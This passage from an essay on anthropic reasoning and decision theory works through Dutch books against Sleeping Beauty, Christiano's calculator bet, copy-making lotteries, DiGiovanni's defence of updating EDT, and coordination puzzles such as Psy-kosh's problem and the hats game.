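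The commercial program Gurobi guarantees the best policy if it finishes, which it did on 17 of the 61 problems. It generally failed on decision trees with more than 20,000 points, or 100,000 in the testing problems. Methods that search only for CDT equilibria could handle trees with millions. The most successful methods were forms of *regret matching*, which makes an act more likely the more the player would have gained so far by choosing it. One version found the best value of any method on 43 problems, compared with 27 for ordinary gradient ascent, and was usually faster.

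In the detailed results, whenever Gurobi finished, the simpler methods had found a policy just as good. Bad equilibria may therefore be less of a problem in practice than the worst cases suggest, at least on problems small enough to check. But on one random problem with 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, while regret matching reached 0.65 and gradient ascent 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which their gradient and regret-matching methods all end at a CDT equilibrium that can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

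## Copies that face the same bet: counting them once or twice

The absent-minded driver reaches the second exit only if he drives past the first, so his plan affects how many decisions he makes. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines the number of decisions, which makes the arithmetic simpler. When Beauty wakes, she can't tell which awakening it is. She gives heads a probability of 1/3 if she uses SIA and 1/2 if she uses minimal SSA.

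If a bookmaker offers Beauty the same bet whenever she wakes, she faces it once after heads and twice after tails. To value the bet properly, she has to account for the extra bet after tails. She can do this with SIA, which makes tails more probable, or with EDT, which counts the winnings from both bets because her choice at one awakening is evidence of her choice at the other. If she uses both, she accounts for the extra bet twice.

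### Briggs's bets

In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) designed two bets that exploit this. A bookmaker offers one on Sunday, before the experiment, and the other each time Beauty wakes. The symbol ε stands for a few cents, enough that an agent who uses EDT and SIA considers each bet slightly better than fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
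| The bet at each awakening | −20 + ε | 5 + ε, twice |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

On Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth 0.5 × (15 + 2ε) + 0.5 × (−15 + ε) = 1.5ε, and Beauty takes it whatever theory she follows. Her theory matters when she wakes:

- EDT with SIA: 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3
- CDT with SIA: 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × (5 + ε) = −10/3 + ε
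- EDT with minimal SSA: 1/2 × (−20 + ε) + 1/2 × 2 × (5 + ε) = −5 + 1.5ε

The EDT agent who uses SIA accepts, and loses $5 − 3ε however the coin lands. The CDT agent declines because she counts only the $5 she could win at this awakening and treats her choice at the other awakening as fixed. The EDT agent who uses minimal SSA counts both wins but thinks tails is no more likely than heads, so she also declines. She values accepting at −5 + 1.5ε, which is also the ex ante value of a policy of accepting at every awakening.

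An agent who combines CDT with minimal SSA would also decline, but she accepts an earlier pair of bets devised by Christopher Hitchcock. Ignoring the few cents, she wins $15 on Sunday's bet if the coin lands tails and loses $15 if it lands heads. At each awakening, she wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She thinks each bet is fair, but together they lose her $5 however the coin lands.

The two books have the same structure. Suppose a bet pays x on heads and y on tails at each awakening. Every agent here accepts it if x + ky is positive, where k is the weight the agent gives to the payoff on tails. The value of k differs between agents.

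| | Minimal SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| **EDT** | k = 2 | k = 4 |

The ex ante value of accepting at every awakening is (x + 2y)/2, so Beauty's choices match the best policy only if k = 2. Hitchcock's bet breaks even at k = 1 and Briggs's at k = 4, so with a few cents added, each can be used to exploit exactly one kind of agent. Conitzer shows more generally that, when Beauty's total payoff is the sum of what she gets at each awakening, a CDT agent who uses thirding always maximises her expected total, while one who uses halving sometimes does not.

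Briggs proved that agents who weight tails correctly are immune to Dutch books, however many times they wake. The proof compares Beauty with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each possible world, for stakes multiplied by the number of times Beauty wakes there. The imaginary agent accepts whenever Beauty does, so a bookmaker who could guarantee a profit from Beauty could also guarantee one from the imaginary agent. Paul Teller had already shown that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from a single bettor who updates by conditionalization. The proof assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at all the awakenings she can't tell apart, that accepting a bet tells her nothing about how the coin landed, and that she has the same evidence whenever she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that without the last assumption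 even an EDT agent who uses halving can lose.

Only some forms of halving keep an EDT agent safe from Dutch books. David Lewis thought that Beauty should raise her probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book against anyone who does this, whichever decision theory she follows. Minimal SSA avoids this Dutch book by keeping the probability at 1/2.

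A Dutch book is a fair criticism of Beauty only if she knows how the bookmaker will behave. Joseph Halpern proposed one against thirding that uses two bets. On Sunday, she bets to win $15 on heads or lose $15 on tails. On Monday, she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads or wins $10 on tails. A thirder who doesn't know what day it is considers the second bet fair, but if she takes both, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. If she knows that the bookmaker comes only on Mondays, however, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday. Her probability for heads then returns to 1/2, the second bet is worth −$5, and she declines it. If he also comes on Tuesday, she makes $5 overall when the coin lands tails.

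Hitchcock's solution was to have the bookmaker sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does. Conitzer thinks this is why such books are damaging. Beauty could know the bookmaker's entire strategy from the start and still accept every bet.

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) questions whether Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. If she instead follows the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected growth rate of her wealth, she bets consistently before and during the experiment and is immune to Dutch books. Suppose she can bet on tails at even odds whenever she wakes, and stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f after heads and by (1 + f)² after tails, and its expected growth rate is highest when f is 1/3. A thirder who considers one awakening at a time would also stake 1/3. But an agent who uses EDT with SIA would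 still give tails twice the proper weight, even when maximising growth, and would stake 3/5.

### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a case without amnesia. Suppose Ann thinks a mathematical statement X is 50% likely to be true. She checks it on a calculator that gives the right answer 99% of the time, and it shows "true". Someone then offers her a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false. With 99% confidence in X, the bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01, so it looks bad.

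Now suppose that the universe is large enough to contain N copies of Ann, each with her own calculator and the same offer. Ann cares about the total that all of them win or lose, and every copy who sees "true" makes the same choice as she does. If X is true, 99% of the copies see "true", and they win $0.99N between them. If X is false, 1% see "true" by mistake, and they lose 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N. Ann can weight these totals by her updated probabilities or by her earlier ones:

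- After updating: 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ +$0.88N
- Ex ante: 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −$4.5N

An EDT agent who updates first therefore accepts the bet. She would keep accepting until the possible loss reached $9,801 for each dollar she could win, as if she were 99.99% sure of X.

Christiano argues that Ann counts the reading twice. She first uses it to raise her confidence in X from 50% to 99%. She then uses it again when she works out how many copies share her choice, because far more of them see "true" if X is true. This can happen whenever the number of copies who see what Ann sees depends on whether X is true, even if the total number of copies is the same in every world, unlike the number of Beauty's awakenings.

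Suppose 1,000 copies go through this with 200 different statements, half of them true. For each true statement, 990 copies win $1 each, and for each false one, 10 copies lose $1,000 each. Over all 200 statements they win $99,000 and lose $1,000,000. Ann's confidence is accurate, since 99% of the copies who see "true" are looking at a true statement. But she calculates how much all the copies together make on the statement that a typical bettor is looking at. That average counts each statement once for every copy who bets on it, so it includes a gain of $990 99,000 times and a loss of $10,000 only 1,000 times. It comes to $880, even though the copies lose about $4,500 per statement. The absent-minded driver made the same mistake when he maximised an average over the exits he sees instead of over his trips.

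The researcher Lukas Finnveden points out that reinforcement learners could pick up this habit from experience. He imagines identical learning programs that are rewarded for the total good they all do, and that all try the same actions. Many programs have just made the bet when it pays off, but only a few when it fails, so wins strengthen the tendency to bet in more programs than losses weaken it. They could all learn to bet while losing money overall.

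Christiano thinks an EDT agent has to keep the second count. If Ann cares about all the copies and her choice is evidence about theirs, she has to add up what they win and lose. So he drops the first count and calculates with the probabilities Ann had before she saw the reading. She then accepts a bet if 0.5 × 0.99N × (gain) is greater than 0.5 × 0.01N × (loss), so she risks up to $99 to win $1, the same odds that someone who is 99% confident would accept. On Christiano's view, updating describes how an EDT agent ends up betting, and she shouldn't update before she calculates.

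Minimal SSA leads to the same bets, but it implies that in a large enough universe, a 99% reliable calculator gives Ann no reason to become more confident in its answers. Some copy of her sees "true" whether or not X is true, so she can exclude neither possibility and her confidence stays at 50%. This implication is much harder to accept than the claim that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes up.

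### Making copies after a win

In Finnveden's example, a lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The buyer cares only about how much money a particular charity gets, and she can cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. The charity gets $10 if she doesn't buy a ticket and $1 on average if she does.

Suppose that she plans to buy a ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies who remember everything up to this moment and nothing after it. If the ticket wins, 1,001 people will at some time have the evidence she has now. If it loses, only she will. SIA weights the two possibilities accordingly:

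P(win) = (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 ≈ 91%

So an EDT agent who uses SIA values the plan at about $91 and buys the ticket. Finnveden considers this close to decisive against combining EDT with SIA.

The charity gets $100 however many copies there are, so this sum counts the winnings only once. The problem arises because the buyer's choice changes how likely she thinks she is to win. Briggs ruled this out in the proof by assuming that a bet is no evidence about its own outcome. Under minimal SSA, she would still put her chance of winning at 1%, since at least one person has her evidence either way. A CDT agent who wasn't already expecting to make copies would also put it at 1%, because what she does after the draw can't cause the ticket to win. As with Briggs's bets, changing either the belief rule or the decision theory removes the problem.

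### If Beauty can commit beforehand

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an EDT agent who uses SIA would take both of Briggs's bets if they came one at a time, but denies that this shows anything wrong with updating.

Suppose Beauty can commit on Sunday to which bets she will take. She has no evidence to update on yet, and she can see that taking every bet is sure to lose her $5 − 3ε. She therefore commits to taking Sunday's bet and refusing the others, which is worth 1.5ε. So someone who reasons as she does can avoid being exploited if she can commit in advance.

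Critics may ask in what sense Beauty accepts SIA if she arranges not to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that EDT tells her to choose the best available act, and her commitment has made one act unavailable. Similarly, someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party can still want to drive later that evening.

This seems right as far as it goes, but Beauty would pay up to $5 − 1.5ε on Sunday to bind herself, even though her aims won't change and nobody will mislead her. She is in the same position as Mary, the EDT agent who would pay not to hear who was going to win her bet. Neither a CDT agent who uses SIA nor an EDT agent who uses minimal SSA needs the commitment.

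A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay raises another objection. People often expect to be better informed later, so instead of committing to particular choices, they would do better to commit to a way of reasoning, judging every future choice by the probabilities they have now. If most agents eventually do this, hardly any will still update in the way DiGiovanni defends, and it would be strange if almost everyone had good reason to give up the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni doesn't find this strange, because those agents are following a commitment their earlier selves made, and he has no such commitment to follow. He also thinks that an agent who makes this commitment should base it on everything she has learned by then.

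### If she cannot commit

DiGiovanni thinks that Beauty should take the bet when she wakes if nobody offers her a commitment. She no longer has the standpoint from which the two bets looked like a sure loss. She now believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, and she knows that her choice settles what she does at both awakenings. He sees no reason for her to ignore either fact. He cites Hedden's view in support, which treats a person's selves at different times much like separate people.

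DiGiovanni adds that the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist, so Beauty has no reason to give it the weight it had on Sunday. This would be a good reply if she had seen the coin. But she doesn't know which of the two worlds is real, and she knew on Sunday that she would wake up with exactly this evidence whichever way it landed. The change since Sunday is that, according to SIA, waking up is evidence for tails, so the appeal to a new standpoint adds little to the case for SIA itself.

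The comparison with separate people is also weaker here than it was for Christensen's married couple. Beauty's selves share a bank account, want the same thing, and agree about the odds when they wake. She could judge each choice by its effect on ex ante value, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* recommends. DiGiovanni would say that this assumes what it needs to show. He admits that he can't refute someone who takes as basic the principle that choices should be best according to the earlier probabilities. But he objects that the Dutch book was supposed to support that principle, and it persuades only people who already accept it.

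That complaint has some force against the Dutch book, but less against the calculator bet. We can see what is wrong there without supposing that Ann should be loyal to her earlier self. By assumption, she cares about the total that all the copies win or lose, and she chooses by a sum that counts each total once for every copy who bets. An agent could deliberately maximise that sum, but that isn't Ann's aim in the example.

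### Copies who might choose differently

DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update doesn't guarantee good results. The proofs that favour EDT with minimal SSA assume that people with exactly the same evidence always make the same choice, and an example he adapts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith violates that assumption.

Ten people sit in separate cubicles. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives a red jacket to one of them, chosen at random. If it lands tails, he gives one to everyone. He then offers each person in a red jacket a bet that pays $1 + C on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × 1 to each person, so it is a good policy only if C is more than 9.

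A woman sees that she has a red jacket. All ten people reason about the problem in the same way, but unconscious differences might still lead them to different choices. Let m be the number of people, including her, whose choices are linked to hers. She cares about everyone's winnings. She is the only bettor if the coin landed heads, but her choice determines m bets if it landed tails. With minimal SSA, she gives heads and tails a probability of one half each and accepts if 1 + C is more than m. With SIA, she considers tails ten times as likely as heads and accepts if 1 + C is more than 10m.

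| People whose choices match hers (m) | Minimal SSA accepts if C is above | SIA accepts if C is above | Good policy if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 39 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 9 |

Minimal SSA gives the right answer if all ten choose alike, and SIA does if they choose independently. If their choices are partly correlated, both are wrong, because she counts too few of the losses on tails with minimal SSA and too many with SIA. Anyone who picks a belief rule for its betting results would need a different rule for every degree of correlation.

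This is a good objection to minimal SSA as a fix, but it doesn't affect Christiano's method, which uses the probabilities from before anyone saw a jacket. If the coin lands heads, the single jacket has an m/10 chance of going to one of the m people who choose as she does. If it lands tails, all m of them have jackets. Accepting is therefore worth 0.5 × (m/10) × (1 + C) − 0.5 × m, which is positive only when C is more than 9, whatever m is. To use this method, she has to consider that someone else might have received the jacket, which minimal SSA doesn't allow once she is wearing it.

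### Should beliefs depend on a decision theory?

DiGiovanni's last argument is that if Beauty should use SIA when she follows CDT and minimal SSA when she follows EDT, then the probability she gives heads depends on how she thinks people ought to choose. If she is unsure which decision theory is right, it isn't clear what she should believe about the coin. The betting results also depend on whether she cares about her other selves, so becoming more selfish could change her probabilities too. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should work like this.

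He thinks that SIA and maximal SSA have support that doesn't come from betting. The probability that I would see x in a world w breaks down into two factors:

P(I see x | w) = P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who see x) / (all observers in w)

This gives maximal SSA if I was certain to exist in any world suited to my existence, and SIA if my chance of existing in a world was proportional to its number of observers. The fraction assumes that I could equally well have been any of the observers. Defenders of minimal SSA deny this, saying that I could only have been the person I am. One commenter objects that DiGiovanni calls the assumption plausible without arguing for it. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for minimal SSA, so this part of his case shows only that updating is a reasonable option.

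The same commenter compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint. In one, the red goes in before the blue, and in the other it goes in after. Either recipe works alone, but someone who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. DiGiovanni replies that SIA and EDT aren't recipes for the same thing, since SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. He also denies that his goal is to match the best ex ante policy.

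Briggs offers a different reason to think that belief and decision theory are connected, based on accuracy and not on money. Suppose that Beauty gives heads a probability of c whenever she wakes, and measure her inaccuracy by the Brier score. Her expected inaccuracy depends on whether the score after tails adds up her two awakenings or averages them:

- Total: 0.5 × (1 − c)² + 0.5 × 2c², which is lowest at c = 1/3
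- Average: 0.5 × (1 − c)² + 0.5 × c², which is lowest at c = 1/2

Briggs argues that CDT favours the total because Beauty's accuracy at one awakening doesn't cause her accuracy at the other, so each should count separately. EDT favours the average, because accuracy at one is a sure sign of accuracy at the other, and the total would reward her for leaning too far towards tails. If this is right, an EDT agent has a reason to adopt the credences that minimal SSA gives even if she never bets. But someone could follow EDT and still want to minimise total inaccuracy across her awakenings, which favours 1/3, so it is doubtful that EDT alone settles which score to use.

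DiGiovanni's argument about belief seems stronger than the rest of his defence, but it isn't enough to defend his position. His opponents can say that Beauty should refuse the bet without saying that she should be less confident in tails. Carlsmith has remarked that some writers on these puzzles seem keen to adjust their beliefs to bet in a certain way, when they could simply bet that way. DiGiovanni's essay notes that it makes no difference to an updateless EDT agent which rule she uses to form her beliefs. Such an agent could think that tails is twice as likely as heads, expect to win if she takes the bet, and still turn it down because accepting is a bad policy.

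In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni gives a more general reason to resist. He argues that a strong feeling about what to do in some case isn't itself a reason to do it, though it may help people find one. A Dutch book shows that a pattern of choices has a bad result, but it doesn't show what is wrong with any particular choice. He thinks this arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, and to avoid a loss he would rather add a commitment than change his beliefs or his decision theory. The claim that Ann counts the calculator's reading twice can meet his standard, because it identifies a step in her calculation that someone could reject. The lottery is a harder case for the critics, because the step to reject could belong to either SIA or EDT.

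### Is updating at fault, or EDT?

Finnveden (2026) describes these failures as avoidable accounting errors. He contrasts them with cases where a person's values change, or where she has to weigh the benefits of information against its downsides. Ann faces neither conflict when she reads her calculator. He also finds it telling that EDT agents who update can fall for Dutch books that CDT agents avoid. These agents can accept a guaranteed loss, which is worse than missing out on gains that a cleverer policy would have brought them.

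One reply to Finnveden is that the problem lies in EDT rather than in updating. On this view, what the updating agent does in the calculator case isn't obviously wrong. Buying the lottery ticket is wrong, but the agent buys it because EDT recommends whatever act would be the best news. By making copies after a win, the agent arranges to get good news about the ticket, and a theory that ranks acts by their effects would not recommend doing this. The remedy would then be to replace EDT and keep updating.

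Defenders of EDT ask whether an agent who follows it ever chases good news in a harmful way *without* updating. Mary is not an example, because she backs the worse team only after she has updated on the announcement. The same goes for XOR blackmail, in which a perfect predictor sends someone a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has struck her home or she is going to pay, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that her home is safe, so an EDT agent who updates will pay. Before any letter arrives, she can see that a policy of paying costs her money and does nothing to prevent disasters.

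The smoking case is a better example for critics of EDT, because a woman who follows EDT abstains before she has updated on anything. In the usual defence, she updates on her own desire to smoke, after which EDT no longer requires her to abstain. Since updating corrects EDT's answer here but causes the mistake in the lottery, it is hard to hold that updating is always the source of EDT's mistakes.

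DiGiovanni agrees that the copying cases resemble the smoking case and XOR blackmail, but he is willing to accept EDT's implications in all of them. He points out that in XOR blackmail, someone who has received the letter and doesn't pay cannot find her home undamaged. If she wanted to avoid paying, she should have committed herself earlier.

Finnveden's proposal also has a drawback. It requires EDT agents to choose by the probabilities they had before they learned anything, so they need to know what those probabilities were. Real people have never had a complete and consistent set of them. They form a view on a question when it comes up, which already involves learning and reasoning. Finnveden has a clearer idea of his current beliefs than of his prior, and he says this has made him less happy with EDT.

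## Correlated selves with different information

Beauty had the same evidence at every awakening, and the copies of Ann who saw "true" on their calculators all had the same evidence too. It therefore seemed natural to treat each set of choices as a single decision. It is less obvious which people are making the same decision when they share a goal and think alike but know different things.

### Ten people and a charity

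*Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes ten people who all want a charity to get as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. He randomly picks one of them to be a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says yes or no, and the organiser donates money according to their answers.

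| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say no | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, and a policy of saying no is worth $700. If the ten could talk beforehand, they would agree to say no.

Suppose Ann is one of the ten and learns that she is a decider. She had a 10% chance of this if the coin landed heads and a 90% chance if it landed tails, so tails is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% likely. If everyone says yes, the expected donation seems to be 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. Any other decider can make the same calculation, and if they all say yes as a result, they cost the charity $150 on average.

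The problem began as a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described copies of one person waking in green or red rooms. He argued that the copies would do badly if they updated on the colour they saw, and that this was a reason not to update on such evidence. In a comment titled *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, the forum user Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with 20 ordinary people. Each draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone with a green marble votes on a bet. If they all accept, each person with a green marble gains $1 and each person with a red one loses $3. Before the draw, the bet's expected value to the group is −$20, but anyone who draws a green marble and updates on it will calculate +$5.60. The example involves no copying or memory loss, so if Yudkowsky's argument works, it also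 counts against ordinary updating.

Copying and amnesia matter in the earlier cases because they make the number of people in a given position depend on the facts in question. The organiser does the same by assigning roles. Even a rule as cautious as minimal SSA still makes tails 90% likely for Ann. "Ann is a decider" is an ordinary fact about the world, and the rule excludes the possibility that she isn't one because nobody would then have her evidence.

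A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that however the coin lands, nine of the ten people will guess it correctly from their roles. If it lands heads, the one person who is misled is the only decider. So although each person has a 90% chance of being right, the person who is wrong has a 50% chance of being in charge.

*Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* adds a private bet to the marble version. Each person wins $10 for guessing the coin correctly and loses $10 otherwise. Ann should bet on tails, which has an expected value of $8 for her, and still say no to the organiser. The post explains this by giving her two probabilities for tails, 90% for herself and 50% for "a decider", since there will be a decider however the coin lands. The advice is right, but calling the 50% a probability for tails is misleading. Ann knows that she is a decider, and her only probability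 for tails is 90%. The 50% is the weight she should give tails when she evaluates what deciders in general do.

Another suggestion is that each decider should take credit for only her share of the donation. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and saying no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. This gives the right answer because dividing by the number of deciders cancels the effect of updating. But the suggestion is otherwise hard to justify, because Ann cares about how much the charity gets and not about her share of the credit.

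If Ann follows CDT, she treats the other deciders' answers as fixed. When she expects them to say no, saying no is worth $700 and saying yes only 0.1 × $100 = $10. When she expects them to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no only 0.1 × $700 = $70. A comment on *Anthropical paradoxes* finds the same two stable policies in the marble version. CDT deciders can therefore get stuck on the worse policy, but if they have agreed to say no, each has a reason to keep the agreement. An EDT decider who believes that the others will answer as she does compares $910 for yes with $700 for no, so she breaks the agreement.

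### Three players in hats

*The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) describes a similar conflict among three players who want to maximise their joint winnings. In the dark, each player gets a white hat or a black hat with equal probability. The hats have a 3/4 chance of not all being the same colour, so the group pays a bookie $3 for a ticket that pays $4 in that case. When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own.

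At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour. Her own hat is as likely to match them as not, so she now thinks the ticket is worth only $2. The bookie offers to buy it back for $2.67. If a player who sees a matching pair always sells, the group loses 33 cents whatever colours the hats are.

Suppose Alice sees a matching pair. If all three hats match, the other two players see matching pairs as well, and the group needs only one seller. If they don't all match, she is the only player who sees a pair. So if she is sure the others would volunteer to sell, her offer makes a difference only when the ticket is about to pay out, and she should keep quiet. If she expects them to keep quiet, she should volunteer. Bovens and Rabinowicz calculate that players who can't confer, and who treat one another as independent, should each volunteer with a probability of about 0.29.

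| What players do when they see a matching pair | Expected gain from the buyback, before the lights go on |
|---|---|
| All volunteer | −$0.33 |
| Each volunteers with probability 0.29 | +$0.14 |
| Only one player, named in advance, volunteers | +$0.33 |

They compare these plans to myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice, with the other players in place of later selves. An EDT player who is sure the others choose as she does might also consider only whether all of them should volunteer or none. After seeing a pair, she values volunteering at 0.5 × 2.67 − 0.5 × 1.33 = $0.67, so she volunteers and the group loses.

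In *Bets on hats* (2011), Bovens and Rabinowicz connect the puzzle to violations of what they call the Group-Reflection Principle. Everyone knows in advance that some player will soon think it only 50% likely that the hats differ. If Alice knew she would be that player, Reflection would require her to lower her probability now. But nobody knows which player it will be, so they all stay at 75%.

The same reasoning applies to committees. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine an expedition voting on whether okapis live in a certain forest. Okapis are hard to spot but hard to mistake for anything else. If a member saw none, her vote matters only if the others are evenly split. In that case several of them probably did see one, which gives her a reason to vote yes. But if everyone who saw nothing voted yes, the expedition would report okapis even when nobody had seen one, so the best rule is for such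 members to vote yes only some of the time.

### White and Black

Sleeping Beauty's evidence can also differ between awakenings. In the philosopher Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty case, she sees a slip of coloured paper whenever she wakes. A second coin toss decides whether Monday's slip is red and Tuesday's blue, or the other way round. Under minimal SSA, seeing red rules out only the case where the first coin landed heads and Monday's slip was blue. That leaves three equally likely cases, so her probability for heads is 1/3, although the slip's colour has nothing to do with the first coin.

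An EDT agent who uses minimal SSA was safe from Briggs's bets as long as Beauty always had the same evidence. Now that it varies, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. If she also thinks she would make the same choice on seeing blue, she counts two wins on tails, so she takes the bets and loses about $5 whatever happens.

Some halfers deny that the paper should change Beauty's probability for heads. Conitzer therefore designed a case in which halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities, and then adapted it for two people. The two Beauties, White and Black, are psychological twins who bet from a joint account and both want to maximise its balance. There is a 1/4 chance that only White will wake, a 1/4 chance that only Black will, and a 1/2 chance that both will, in separate rooms. They take one set of bets beforehand, and each is offered another bet if she wakes.

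| | Only White wakes | Both wake | Only Black wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets beforehand | +$22 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Bets on waking | −$24 | +$9 each | −$24 |
| Total if they accept every bet | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The bets beforehand are worth 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = $1, so the twins take them. When White wakes, she can exclude the possibility that only Black woke. SIA and minimal SSA both give her a probability of 2/3 that Black is awake too. If she follows EDT and expects Black to choose as she does, accepting the new bet is worth:

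2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = $4

She accepts, and Black also accepts if she wakes, so they are certain to lose $2. A CDT agent counts only the $9 from her own bet. She values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −$2 and refuses.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. White counts Black's winnings when both are awake but leaves out Black's loss when Black is awake alone, because her evidence rules out that case. Including that loss gives 0.5 × 18 − 0.25 × 24 − 0.25 × 24 = −$3, which is what the policy of accepting was worth beforehand.

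White could avoid the loss by denying that her choice is evidence about Black's. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. The link doesn't have to be perfect for White to accept the bet. Let d be the amount by which White's accepting raises her probability that Black would accept. The bet is then worth 2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 8 = 6d − 2 to her, so she takes it whenever d is more than 1/3.

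One might reply, as Christensen did about the married couple, that White and Black are two people, so their joint loss doesn't show that either is irrational. Conitzer admits that a Dutch book against two agents is a less clear sign of irrationality than one against a single agent. But White and Black have exactly the same preferences, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could also have agreed beforehand to refuse the later bets, so Easwaran and Stern's conditions for criticising a group seem to be met.

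### Two statements, one proof each

Finnveden arrived at almost the same case in a different way. In Finnveden's version, Ann considers two mathematical statements and thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being true. She has time to try to prove only one, and a copy of her elsewhere tries to prove the other. Anyone who tries to prove a true statement succeeds.

Ann proves hers, so the probability that both are true rises from 25% to 50%. Someone then offers her a bet that pays $1 if both are true and costs her $2 otherwise, and her copy gets the same offer if she succeeds too. Judged alone, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.50. But suppose Ann follows EDT, cares about their total winnings and expects her copy to choose as she does. If both statements are true, both of them bet and they win $2 between them. If only hers is true, she bets alone and loses $2. So she values accepting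 at:

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = $0

She is indifferent at these odds and would accept slightly better ones. Before either proof, four possibilities are equally likely. The two win $2 if both statements are true, lose $2 if exactly one is, and make no bet if neither is. Their expected total is 0.25 × (2 − 2 − 2) = −$0.50.

Finnveden also turns this into a pair of bets that Ann can lose but never win. Before she starts, she agrees to pay $1 if both statements are true and to receive $1.10 if only hers is. If she finds a proof, she accepts a second bet, which pays her $0.70 if both are true and costs her $1.20 if only hers is. In total, she loses $0.30 if both are true and $0.10 if only hers is, and she breaks even if hers is false.

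This is Conitzer's case with slightly different probabilities. Waking in a white room corresponds to proving one statement, and waking in a black room to proving the other. The result would be the same if Ann and her copy were running two physics experiments instead. Finnveden thinks the case counts against updating on proofs, though less strongly than the lottery case counts against updating on observations. In both versions, the problem arises because Ann updates while her choice is correlated with that of someone who has learned something else. If Ann expected only people who had proved *her* statement to choose as she does, she would risk no more than $1 to win $1, and the two of them would break even on average.

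### The opposite reading

For the calculator bet, widening the group corrects the mistake. When Ann counted only the copies who saw "true", she was willing to risk $9,801 to win $1. Now suppose that the copies who see "false" can bet on X being false at the same odds. Ann thinks they are all deciding whether to trust their calculators, so she expects them to choose as she does. Suppose that a correct bet wins $1 and an incorrect one loses L dollars. Whether X is true or false, 99% of the N copies have a correct reading and 1% don't, so together they make:

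0.99N × 1 − 0.01N × L

The total is the same in both cases, so it doesn't matter whether Ann puts X at 50% or 99%. She accepts if L is below $99, as she should. She no longer sees "true" as a sign that more people are betting with her, because everyone bets whatever the calculator shows.

This works only if the copies with the opposite reading are also offered a bet. If the bookmaker approaches only those who see "true", the others add nothing to the total, however closely their choices are linked to Ann's, and she goes back to risking $9,801.

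### The same evidence, loosely linked

White and Black make the same choice despite having different evidence, whereas the people in the red-jacket case from *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* have the same evidence but might not make the same choice. In that case, one person has a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. The bet pays $1 + C on heads and costs $1 on tails.

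Suppose C is 6. If everyone in a jacket accepts, the group wins $7 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so the policy of accepting has an expected value of −$1.50. Now suppose one wearer's acceptance makes her 50 percentage points more confident that each of the others would accept. On tails, her choice then accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 bets. With minimal SSA, she still thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she values accepting at 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 5.5 = $0.75. She therefore takes the bet, and the others can reason in the same way.

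Because she doesn't update, the other bettors enter her sum only through her choice. Each of them counts for half, so she gives too little weight to what they would lose. The problem disappears if the link between her choice and theirs is strong enough. At C = 6, she refuses if accepting would raise her confidence that each of the others would accept by more than two thirds.

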